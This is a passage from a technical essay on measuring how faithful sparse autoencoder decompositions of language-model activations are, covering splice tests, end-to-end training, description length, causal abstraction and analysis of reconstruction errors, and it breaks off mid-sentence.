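A small increase in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute. Suppose that in a family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, and the largest model has a loss of 2.0. If replacing its activations raises the loss to 2.2, the resulting model is equivalent to one trained with 10 percent of the compute. If the loss rises by only 0.1 nats, it is equivalent to one trained with $10^{-0.5}$, or 32 percent, of the compute. In practice, each tenfold increase usually lowers the loss by less as models grow, so the same increase in loss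 is equivalent to losing a larger share of the compute in a larger model.

The measure is useful because it reflects how hard it is to reduce the loss by the last few tenths of a nat. But it needs a series of models trained in the same way at different sizes, which OpenAI had for GPT-4 and most outside researchers don't have for the models they study. Two models with the same average loss can also be good at different things, so the spliced GPT-4 didn't necessarily behave like a smaller model. Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens and placed the SAE five-sixths of the way through the network, where few layers remain to amplify an error. An SAE in the middle of the model, or a test on longer documents, might have given a different figure.

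The 10 percent figure is dated, since it describes one SAE for one model in 2024. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still relied on it as evidence that reconstruction errors do serious harm, and added that researchers had not adequately measured how these errors affect generated text. Average loss on existing text doesn't measure this effect, because when a model generates its own text, an early mistake can affect hundreds of later tokens.

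### When error and damage disagree

The splice test takes more compute than FVU, so it matters whether the two give different results. For SAEs that differ only in size, the splice test may add little. Gao and colleagues found that as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, KL divergence and the increase in loss both followed a clean power law in squared error. But the relationship changed with the SAE's design. At the same squared error, top-k SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than the alternatives did, so comparing designs by squared error alone would have underrated top-k SAEs.

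Comparisons between models are less reliable still. In the experiments behind *Your SAE looks solved*, the author trained 36 top-k SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, at three depths and six values of L0. These are the results halfway through each model with 8 active features:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
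| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131 |
| Increase in loss from splicing | 66% | 76.5% |

The larger model's SAE explains much more of the variance at this depth than the smaller model's, but splicing it in raises the loss more. Both differences held at all six values of L0. The main reason the two measures disagree is that the larger model's activations vary 18 times as much, apparently along very few directions, so a large error is still a small fraction of the variance.

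The author acknowledges in the log that the confidence intervals for the two models overlap at 8 active features, and that each SAE trained on only 10 million tokens, which probably hurt the larger ones more. When the author retrained the 32-feature SAEs on 100 million tokens, the larger model's SAE did better on the splice test too. The results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are harder to decompose, but better evidence that explained variance can hide a big difference in quality. In Pythia-70M, training the 8-feature SAE on five times as many tokens raised explained variance only from 0.807 to 0.863, but halved the loss increase from 66 to 33 percent.

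The log's general explanation is that small errors change the loss by approximately

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g^\top(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An error along $g$ matters and an error perpendicular to it hardly does, at least for small errors.

### SAE errors and random errors of the same length

Errors of the same length can be harmful or harmless depending on their direction. *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) tested how harmful SAE errors are in GPT-2 small, using 2 million tokens of text. At each layer, Gurnee compared the KL divergence from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction with the KL divergence from substituting a random point at the same distance from the original activation. One would have expected the trained SAE's reconstruction to do less harm than the random point.

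Replacing residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions gave a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as replacing them with the random points, depending on the layer, and a loss increase roughly 2 to 4 times as high. For SAEs on attention outputs, which replace only one of the terms in the residual stream, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

Several controls ruled out simple explanations for why SAE errors do more damage than random ones. Shrinkage makes reconstructions too short, but shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions, and lengthening the reconstruction to match the original made them slightly worse. Errors at neighbouring tokens might also have reinforced each other, while random ones cancelled out. Gurnee therefore replaced the activation at just one token in each of 16,000 texts, and the SAE error still did more than twice as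 much damage as the random one.

The gap varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstructions for individual tokens with 500 random points and found that some were about as harmful as a typical random point, while others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at others. Rare tokens did no worse than common ones. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that papers should report KL divergence for both the SAE and the random points.

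Gurnee also doubted whether random points were a fair comparison, because activations don't spread evenly in all directions. If the model used only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions, while an SAE's errors would fall mostly in the used ones.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that SAE errors did much more damage than errors in a uniformly random direction. They then built more realistic errors by taking the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, or between two artificial ones with the same means and correlations as real ones, and scaling it to the length of the SAE's error. An earlier baseline had moved the activation under test towards another one, which partly erases the original and so exaggerates the effect. The new baselines avoid this because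 neither difference involves the activation under test. Their KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's, and at layer 6 the two were nearly the same across SAEs with different L0s. At some other layers a gap remained, which nobody has fully explained.

So SAE errors are probably not unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble natural changes in activations. This is only mildly reassuring, because splicing still increases the loss by just as much. It also suggests that ordinary SAEs preserve what the model uses no better than adding a random but realistic error of the same size would.

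One reader of Gurnee's post offered an explanation more favourable to SAEs, arguing that later layers respond to particular directions and ignore small amounts of interference in them. A random error spreads thinly over all these directions, so the model mostly filters it out. An SAE that had found the right directions but slightly wrong strengths would concentrate its error on a few of them, so it would do more damage because its features were good. Gurnee replied that if this fully explained the result, the SAE should be worse than random at nearly every token, and it wasn't. The two agreed on follow-up tests, but the evidence from GPT-2 alone hasn't settled the argument.

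Another proposed explanation is that the sparsity penalty may keep the SAE from learning features that are active on most tokens, such as the roughly 20 dimensions that GPT-2 small uses to represent a token's position. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones, which fits Gurnee's view that the errors are systematic.

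GPT-2's predictions change little when researchers push an activation a short way in some direction, then change abruptly when they push it further. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found the same kind of stable region around reconstructions as around real activations, with a small systematic shift in where the abrupt change occurred. Reconstructions therefore do not fall wholly outside what the model can handle.

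### Training on the model's output

If squared error is the wrong target, one solution is to train the SAE on the splice test itself. Braun and colleagues did this with their end-to-end SAEs, which minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and spliced models, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The model's own weights stay frozen. This loss does not require the reconstruction to resemble the activation.

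The table shows how much GPT-2 small's loss increases for SAEs with roughly equal L0 at three layers, with L0 in brackets. The last column is for the version that also penalises changes to later activations.

| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end, matching later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
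| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

The gains are large at layers 2 and 6 and smaller at layer 10. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gains, since giving the ordinary SAEs at layer 6 twice as much training text or a bigger dictionary didn't noticeably help them.

The main objection is that an SAE can restore the output by a different route through the later layers. In the invented network, the activation consists of $a$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ and $c$ are always equal, and the next layer outputs $b + c$. An SAE could use one feature to write $2b$ in the second position, with 0 in the third and the average value of 10 in the first. The output would be exactly right on every token, but the FVU would be 102 percent, slightly worse than predicting the mean activation. Another SAE could write the correct values of $b$ and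 $c$ and also get every output right. The KL term would be zero for both, although only the second gives the next layer the inputs it normally receives.

This is why Braun and colleagues added the penalty on later activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = D_{\text{KL}} + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ in the original and spliced models, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The SAE may still discard parts of its own layer's activation, as long as the activations at later layers stay nearly the same. At layer 6, this version also used fewer different features over the dataset, about 15,000 compared with 26,000 for an ordinary SAE with a similar loss increase, and its features were at least as interpretable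 according to automated scoring.

Karvonen got most of the gain with less compute. End-to-end training has to run the language model with and without the splice and then backpropagate through it, and it can't reuse stored activations. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added a KL divergence term for only the last 25 million tokens. Karvonen rescaled the KL term on every batch to match the size of the squared error, so the balance between them didn't need tuning by hand.

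This reduced the loss increase from splicing by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0s of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. At an L0 of 20 it did worse and hadn't fully converged. In the invented family of models, where a loss increase of 0.2 nats was equivalent to losing 90 percent of the compute, cutting that increase by 20 to 50 percent would raise the equivalent compute from 10 percent to between 16 and 32 percent.

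Other quick repairs also helped. A small correction inserted after the SAE gave about 60 percent of the gain, and a very restricted update to the SAE's weights gave more than half. Combining repairs added little, so they were probably all fixing the same error. Karvonen takes this to mean that ordinary SAEs learn meaningful features but share a simple, easily corrected error. If so, some of the loss increase in a splice test comes from slightly wrong strengths or directions rather than missing features, and the raw increase overstates how much the dictionary fails to capture.

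The experiments also support the objection about different routes. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave nearly the same loss as the mixture but much worse squared error, so very different reconstructions can give equally good predictions. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start had similar splice results to the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including one of whether researchers can change one attribute of a thing without affecting others. Karvonen suggests this might be because end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts together, but also allows that the end-to-end features may be closer to what the model uses, and that the tests favour tidy features over accurate ones.

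Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end features matter more to GPT-2 by pushing activations along individual feature directions and measuring how much the output changed. With about 30 active features per token, directions from the purely end-to-end SAE had the least effect, and those from the version trained to match later activations had no more effect than those from ordinary SAEs. Comparing at equal L0 may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, which need fewer features for the same loss, and pushing along a feature that isn't active on a text is an odd test of its normal role. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that training on the output finds the directions the model is most sensitive to.

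Training an SAE on the splice test also makes the test less useful for evaluating that SAE. An end-to-end SAE's low spliced loss partly reflects successful training, and it can't rule out the alternative routes that the training allowed. Braun and colleagues anticipated this worry and answered that it is reasonable to optimise directly for explaining more of the network's performance, because that is what interpretability researchers should want. This is a fair defence of the training method, but for these SAEs a researcher still needs evidence from outside the training objective, such as how the spliced model responds when someone changes its activations.

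## The identity decomposition: why faithfulness needs a second criterion

All the measures so far compare a decomposition with the model, through its activations, its predictions or its response to changes in its internals. An exact copy would score perfectly on all of them, even though it is easy to make and explains nothing.

### A perfect score with no explanation

The identity decomposition returns each activation unchanged. An SAE can implement it with two features per dimension, because for any number

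$$x_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One feature carries the positive values of $x_i$ and the other carries the negative values. For the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation, this takes 1,536 features, with about 768 active on each token. SAEs for GPT-2 small often have dictionaries many times larger, so they have ample room to learn the identity, and it is the sparsity penalty that stops them. The argument against relying on faithfulness alone goes like this:

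1. The reconstruction equals the activation on every token, so the FVU is 0 on familiar and unfamiliar text alike.
2. Splicing gives the later layers exactly the input they normally receive, so the KL divergence is 0 and the loss recovered is 100 percent.
3. There is no residual, so a search for missing features would find none.
4. If a researcher changes the activation, the reconstruction changes in the same way and the later layers respond as they would in the original model. The decomposition uses the model's own mechanism.
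5. The researcher started with 768 numbers that were hard to interpret, and still has the same 768 numbers.

So faithfulness isn't sufficient. A stricter measure of it wouldn't help, because the identity would pass that too.

The transcoder equivalent of the identity decomposition is a copy of the MLP layer's own weights. An MLP layer with ReLU neurons already has the form of a transcoder, so the copy has no error and one feature per neuron. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that the neurons are polysemantic.

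Any rotation of the raw activation is as faithful as the raw activation itself. If $R$ is a rotation matrix, we can set $z = R^\top x$ and rebuild the activation exactly, since $Rz = RR^\top x = x$. There are infinitely many rotations, so we can't use faithfulness to choose a set of axes.

Nobody would publish the identity decomposition as an explanation, but choosing between decompositions by error alone would still push researchers towards it. Neurons may also be more informative than this argument suggests. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, don't use neurons as their parts, but they mention work arguing that neurons are a less wasteful basis than researchers had thought. Even so, the identity decomposition would score perfectly whether or not anyone could interpret the neurons, so its scores wouldn't be evidence that anyone can.

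### Sparsity fails on its own too

Sparsity is the natural second criterion, and it works up to a point in the invented network, where $a$ is 0 or 20, $b$ and $c$ are both 0 or both 2, and the next layer outputs $b + c$. The raw numbers have an L0 of 1.5, since each of the three is non-zero half the time. Rotating the axes replaces $b$ and $c$ with $(b+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(b-c)/\sqrt{2}$. The second of these is always zero, so L0 falls to 1, and the output is $\sqrt{2}$ times the first. Both decompositions are exact, but the rotated one makes it much easier to see what the next layer uses.

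Unfortunately, sparsity favours a worse account over both. The activation takes only four values, one of which is all zeros. A dictionary with a separate feature for each of the other three values is also exact, with an L0 of only 0.75. Someone reading it would see three unrelated cases and have to work out that the output doesn't depend on $a$.

The same trick works on a real model. If we store the activation at every token of a dataset as its own feature, each stored token has one active feature and no error, but the dictionary is only a copy of the dataset. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare very sparse dictionaries of this kind to nearest-neighbour lookup, which handles a new case by finding the most similar stored ones. The reconstruction of a new token would only be as good as its closest match. SAE training doesn't go this far, but sparsity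 pushes in this direction. Olah found that it could make even a toy transcoder devote a feature to a single repeated example.

### Counting the bits

The identity has too many active parts, and the lookup table has too large a dictionary. Description length puts both costs in the same unit. Imagine sending activations to someone who has to rebuild them. The message consists of the code for each token and, once, the decoder that turns codes back into activations:

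$$\text{DL} = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |\text{Dec}|_{\text{bits}}$$

Take an activation with 1,000 dimensions, and allow 8 bits for each number. Sending it directly costs 8,000 bits. Now suppose an SAE rebuilds it from 50 active features out of 32,768. We have to send which features are active and how strongly:

$$\log_2 \binom{32768}{50} + 50 \times 8 \approx 536 + 400 \approx 940 \text{ bits}$$

With a lookup table for $2^{30}$ tokens, about a billion, we only have to send the index of the stored example, which costs 30 bits. But the table itself has 8,000 bits for every token in it. The costs per token, with each dictionary spread over the billion tokens, are:

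| Decomposition | Code | Share of dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| SAE | 940 | 0.24 | 940, plus any residual |
| One feature per stored token | 30 | 8,000 | 8,030 |

The lookup table is slightly worse than sending the activations directly. It would look like the best by far if we counted only the code and not the table. An ordinary decoder has a fixed size, so it adds a negligible amount per activation on a large dataset, but the table grows with the data, so we have to count it.

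The SAE's 940 bits describe the activation only approximately. If its FVU is 10 percent, the numbers in the residual are typically about a third the size of those in the activation, which saves about 1.7 bits on each. The residual would then take about 6,300 bits to send, for a total of about 7,300. Most of the SAE's advantage therefore comes from leaving out the residual, so we have to decide how much error to allow before comparing lengths.

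Ayonrinde and colleagues build this decision into their definition. They fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$, on either the reconstruction error or the damage from splicing, and look for the shortest description that meets it:

$$\text{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min \text{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

In practice, choosing an SAE by minimal description length (MDL) means training many SAEs that meet the tolerance, rounding the feature strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, calculating how many bits each SAE needs, and keeping the one that needs the fewest.

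In the invented network, the account we would want has the shortest description. The strengths are fixed, so we only have to send whether each feature is on. This takes 1 bit per token for a feature that is on half the time and 0.81 bits for one that is on a quarter of the time. The raw numbers take 3 bits, the three-case dictionary takes 2.4, and the rotated account takes 2. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the shortest description depends on how closely two features go together. If they usually occur together, a separate feature for the combination can shorten the description, whereas adding one always lowers L0.

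The result also depends on coding each feature separately. If we instead sent which of the four cases had occurred, the message would take 2 bits, and the three-case dictionary would tie with the rotated account on code length. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding with a further requirement, "independent additivity", meaning that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. They need a requirement like this because the shortest message may be unreadable, like a compressed file.

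One test of the method used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. This is encouraging, but the images are simple, and the judgement that strokes are the right parts was made by eye.

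Their figures for GPT-2 are less convincing. They give 1,405 bits per token for an open SAE with 65 active features, 5,376 for the raw activation, and 13,993 for a dictionary covering every possible 128-token text. They seem to have calculated the last figure by multiplying the 7 bits for a feature's strength by the 1,999 bits for its index. Adding them, as in their formula, gives about 2,000. They acknowledge that the comparison with raw activations is slightly unfair, because the SAE leaves 7 percent of the variance unexplained. If the raw numbers were rounded until they had the same error, ideal coding would take about 1.9 bits per number, or 1,500 bits in total, assuming that the dimensions vary independently and equally. A better code for the SAE would use about 300 fewer bits, so the SAE's description is probably still shorter, but by much less than in the original figures.

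### What "faithfulness first" can mean

If faithfulness strictly came first, we would rank decompositions by error and use simplicity only to break ties. Any exact decomposition would then beat every inexact one, and the top-ranked decomposition of real activations would probably be the raw activations or a rotation of them. People who put faithfulness first must therefore mean something weaker than this.

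The ordinary SAE loss is a weighted sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, so neither takes priority. When the sparsity weight $\lambda$ is 0, the identity achieves zero loss, and when $\lambda$ is very large, every feature is off and the SAE returns a constant. At intermediate values, training drops a feature whenever this reduces the weighted sparsity penalty more than it increases the error, however important that feature is to the model.

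An error limit follows the slogan more literally, since it rules out any decomposition that exceeds it, however simple. But it ignores differences in faithfulness among the decompositions that meet it. With a limit of 10 percent, a decomposition with 9.9 percent error beats one with 1 percent error if its description is a single bit shorter. The choice of limit therefore matters a great deal, and description length can't determine it.

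Parameter decomposition starts from the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues treat all the weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for components $P_c$ that add up to it. They train the components on three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*, \sum_c P_c\Big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

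$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the few components that seem to matter most on input $x$, and $D$ measures how far the output with only those components is from the original output. In the simplicity loss, $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. The loss penalises the singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ of the component's weights in layer $l$, which favours components that use few directions in few layers.

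Each loss excludes a trivial solution that the others allow. If the whole network is a single component, the sum is exact and every input needs only one component, so only the simplicity loss penalizes it. If every weight is its own component, the sum is exact and the components are simple, but each input needs nearly all of them. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors in three toy networks.

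Bushnaq and colleagues describe a lookup table that satisfies these losses. For each data point, it has a simple component that produces the right output on that data point alone. One more component, which is never active, makes the sum equal the network's weights. The outputs are perfect, but the components have nothing to do with how the network works.

Their own method, VPD, excludes this by requiring that any combination of the unneeded components can be switched on or off, fully or partly, without changing the output. The lookup table fails because switching on the component for one text while the model processes another would change the output. No one can test every combination, so training uses random combinations and ones an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

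VPD guarantees faithfulness to the weights by construction. An extra term for each weight matrix holds whatever the learned components miss, so the sum is always exact. This guarantee means little on its own, because the sum would also be exact if the learned components were all zero and the extra terms held the entire network. It becomes meaningful because VPD always treats the extra terms as unneeded, so the outputs must be preserved when those terms are removed.

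Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which needed an average of 205 components per token out of about 10,000 in use. The next-token loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72 with all the learned components on, to 2.84 with the unneeded ones randomly reduced, and to 2.94 with only the needed ones kept. Combinations chosen to be harmful did far more damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst one and 40 after 320 steps. The decomposition therefore only partly meets the requirement that rules out lookup tables.

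They argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, inactive features cause small amounts of interference that mostly cancel out, and a determined search could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction. This is plausible, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also concede that a short description of the weights a network uses is only a proxy for a short description of its computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

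### When the map does the work

The same problem appears in causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A researcher maps parts of the network's hidden state to the algorithm's variables, changes a variable and the matching part of the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. The identity decomposition corresponds to taking the network's own computation as the algorithm and mapping each neuron to itself. The outputs then agree after every intervention, so every network is a perfect abstraction of itself.

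Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more troubling result. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
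- at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, a hidden state that identifies the input contains everything needed to compute any variable in any algorithm. A flexible map can do that computation itself, then produce a hidden state that makes the network give the required output.

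This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and tested a simple algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, interventions on Pythia models matched the algorithm almost perfectly, even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

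Here the algorithm is short, but the map is enormously complicated. If we instead use a network as an abstraction of itself, the map is trivial and the algorithm is enormous. A second criterion therefore has to count the complexity of both, just as description length includes the decoder as well as the code.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. A learned map did badly when they tested it on sentences with names that weren't in its training data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost anything implements almost any computation. The paper accepts that a network implements the algorithm even under a very complicated map, but denies that saying so is always a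 good explanation. Good explanations are compact and help us predict what the network will do in new situations, and a map that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do that.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but isn't a complete solution. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, a somewhat more flexible map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Such an imitation doesn't mean the variable is absent, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

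### Proofs that reward understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by whether it helps prove something about the model. They trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy. A proof is better if its bound is closer to the true accuracy and if checking it takes less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

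Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy exactly, and requires no understanding of how it works. At the other extreme, anyone can prove for free that the accuracy is at least zero. Understanding is useful between these extremes. The models work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to, and proofs can use this to skip most of the checking:

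| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's three computational paths separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the paths work | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Treating the paths separately cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further but weakens the limit, because the explanation isn't completely faithful and the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give a better trade-off between proof length and accuracy.

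A lookup table or a complicated map gains nothing by this standard, since the proof has to include the work of checking it. But the method has been tried only on very small models, and Gross and colleagues identify errors with no apparent structure as a key obstacle to using it on larger ones. Small errors can add up to a large one in the worst case, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Some of the short proofs guaranteed only about 0.0003 percent accuracy for models that were 99.9 percent accurate. A weak guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the remaining noise is hard to bound.

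## Examining what the decomposition leaves out

Researchers can check whether an SAE's errors lack structure by analyzing the residual, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They often call what a decomposition leaves unexplained its dark matter.

In the invented network, the SAE has a feature for $a$ and fills in the average value of 1 for both $b$ and $c$, so its error on every token is $(0,\ b-1,\ c-1)$. This error is a linear function of the activation plus a constant, so fitting such a function to the errors would recover it exactly and show that the SAE captures only one of the three numbers.

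### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark did this for 329 released SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest:

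$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i \left(a^\top x_i - \|e_i\|_2^2\right)^2, \qquad B^* = \arg\min_B \sum_i \|B x_i - e_i\|_2^2$$

The vector $a^*$ predicts the error's squared length, and the matrix $B^*$ predicts the error itself. Both regressions include a constant term. The score for each is $R^2$, the fraction of the target's variance that the prediction explains.

The $R^2$ for predicting the error's length was mostly between 70 and 95 percent, and lower at the first few and last few layers, so the headline figure of over 90 percent is near the top of the range. Simpler quantities, such as the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss on the token, predicted it much less well. Token identity was the better predictor only in the first few layers.

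The error vector was harder to predict. $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 percent, summarized as about half in the headline result, and was lower for SAEs with more features or a higher L0. Shrinkage could explain part of this predictability, because Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the activations. But the cosine similarity between the predicted errors and the activations was only about 0.5, and it would have been 1 if $B^*$ had only been correcting for shrinkage.

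Engels and colleagues then measured what remains unexplained after adding the predicted error to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + B^* x)$$

Suppose that an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and that we can predict 60 percent of its error linearly. Its nonlinear FVU is about 0.12. A wider SAE with an FVU of 0.20, of which we can predict only 40 percent, would have about the same nonlinear FVU. Roughly this happened at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. At a given L0, wider SAEs had smaller but less linearly predictable errors, so the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. At the other four layers studied, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as the SAEs got wider, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to be sure.

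Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues tested this on every pair of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with an L0 of about 60. They multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant and checked how well the result predicted the larger SAE's squared error. The predictions were good for every pair but got worse as the gap in size grew. When they split the errors on a sample of tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank with width and the nonlinear part stayed mostly constant, so the constant average isn't the result of gains on some tokens canceling losses on others.

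### What the two parts might contain

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus something dense, which could be noise or a structure that a few directions can't capture:

$$x = \sum_i w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction and $w_i$ is its strength. If the SAE has learned only the most common features, its error is

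$$e = \sum_{\text{missing}} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

where the last term contains the mistakes that the SAE makes on features it has learned. These mistakes are usually nonlinear. For example, a feature with a firing threshold of 2 would ignore an amount of 1.5 and reproduce an amount of 3. The error would be 0 for an amount of 0, 1.5 for 1.5, and 0 again for 3, and no linear function fits all three.

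Missing features would also explain why the error's length is so predictable. Suppose an SAE has missed two features with perpendicular unit directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, which have strengths of 3 and 4 whenever they are active. If we choose $a = 3y_1 + 4y_2$, then $a^\top x$ is 9 when only the first is active and 25 when both are, which is the squared length of the error in each case. This assumes the features the SAE has learned are perpendicular to both. The prediction gets worse if a missing feature's strength varies across the tokens where it is active.

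The length of a vector made up of missing features should be easy to predict from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that the length of the linear part of the error was notably easier to predict than that of the nonlinear part. They also trained new SAEs on each part, using the errors of an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part, and the features from the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for two parts that are supposed to differ in kind.

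Engels and colleagues got clearer results from a synthetic test. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, since they knew exactly which features these contained. They deleted some features to imitate a smaller dictionary, then added random noise to the activations to imitate dense structure and to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's own mistakes. Their estimates of the two kinds of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. This suggests that the linear part of a real error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces.

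However, the test failed on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even with no noise added, the estimated nonlinear part changed with the number of deleted features. This is to be expected because in superposition the missing features share directions with the learned ones, and no linear map can fully separate them, so some missing features end up in the nonlinear part. The nonlinear FVU is therefore better understood as an upper limit on the error the SAE introduces. How far it overstates that error depends on how the model's features are arranged, which nobody knows.

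The model is sensitive to both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues added one part at a time back to the reconstruction and spliced the result into the model. Each part undid about as much of the increase in loss as its size would predict, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. If the nonlinear part were noise in directions that later layers ignore, adding it back would have done almost nothing.

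### Whether a larger dictionary removes the residual

If the residual were all missing features, larger SAEs would eventually find them. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with L0 near 60, Engels and colleagues found that FVU followed a power law in the number of features $n$ plus a constant:

$$\text{FVU}(n) \approx A\,n^{-\alpha} + c$$

The constant $c$ was higher than the nonlinear FVU, so the error divides into three parts. The part that follows the power law comes from absent features, which a larger SAE would learn. The gap between $c$ and the nonlinear FVU is linear error that would remain at any SAE size. The remaining error, equal to the nonlinear FVU, is nonlinear.

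Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to their GPT-4 SAEs, and published its coefficients. For $n$ features, of which $k$ are active,

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

where $L$ is the FVU. The second term is the floor, and it doesn't depend on $n$. With 128 active features, the formula gives:

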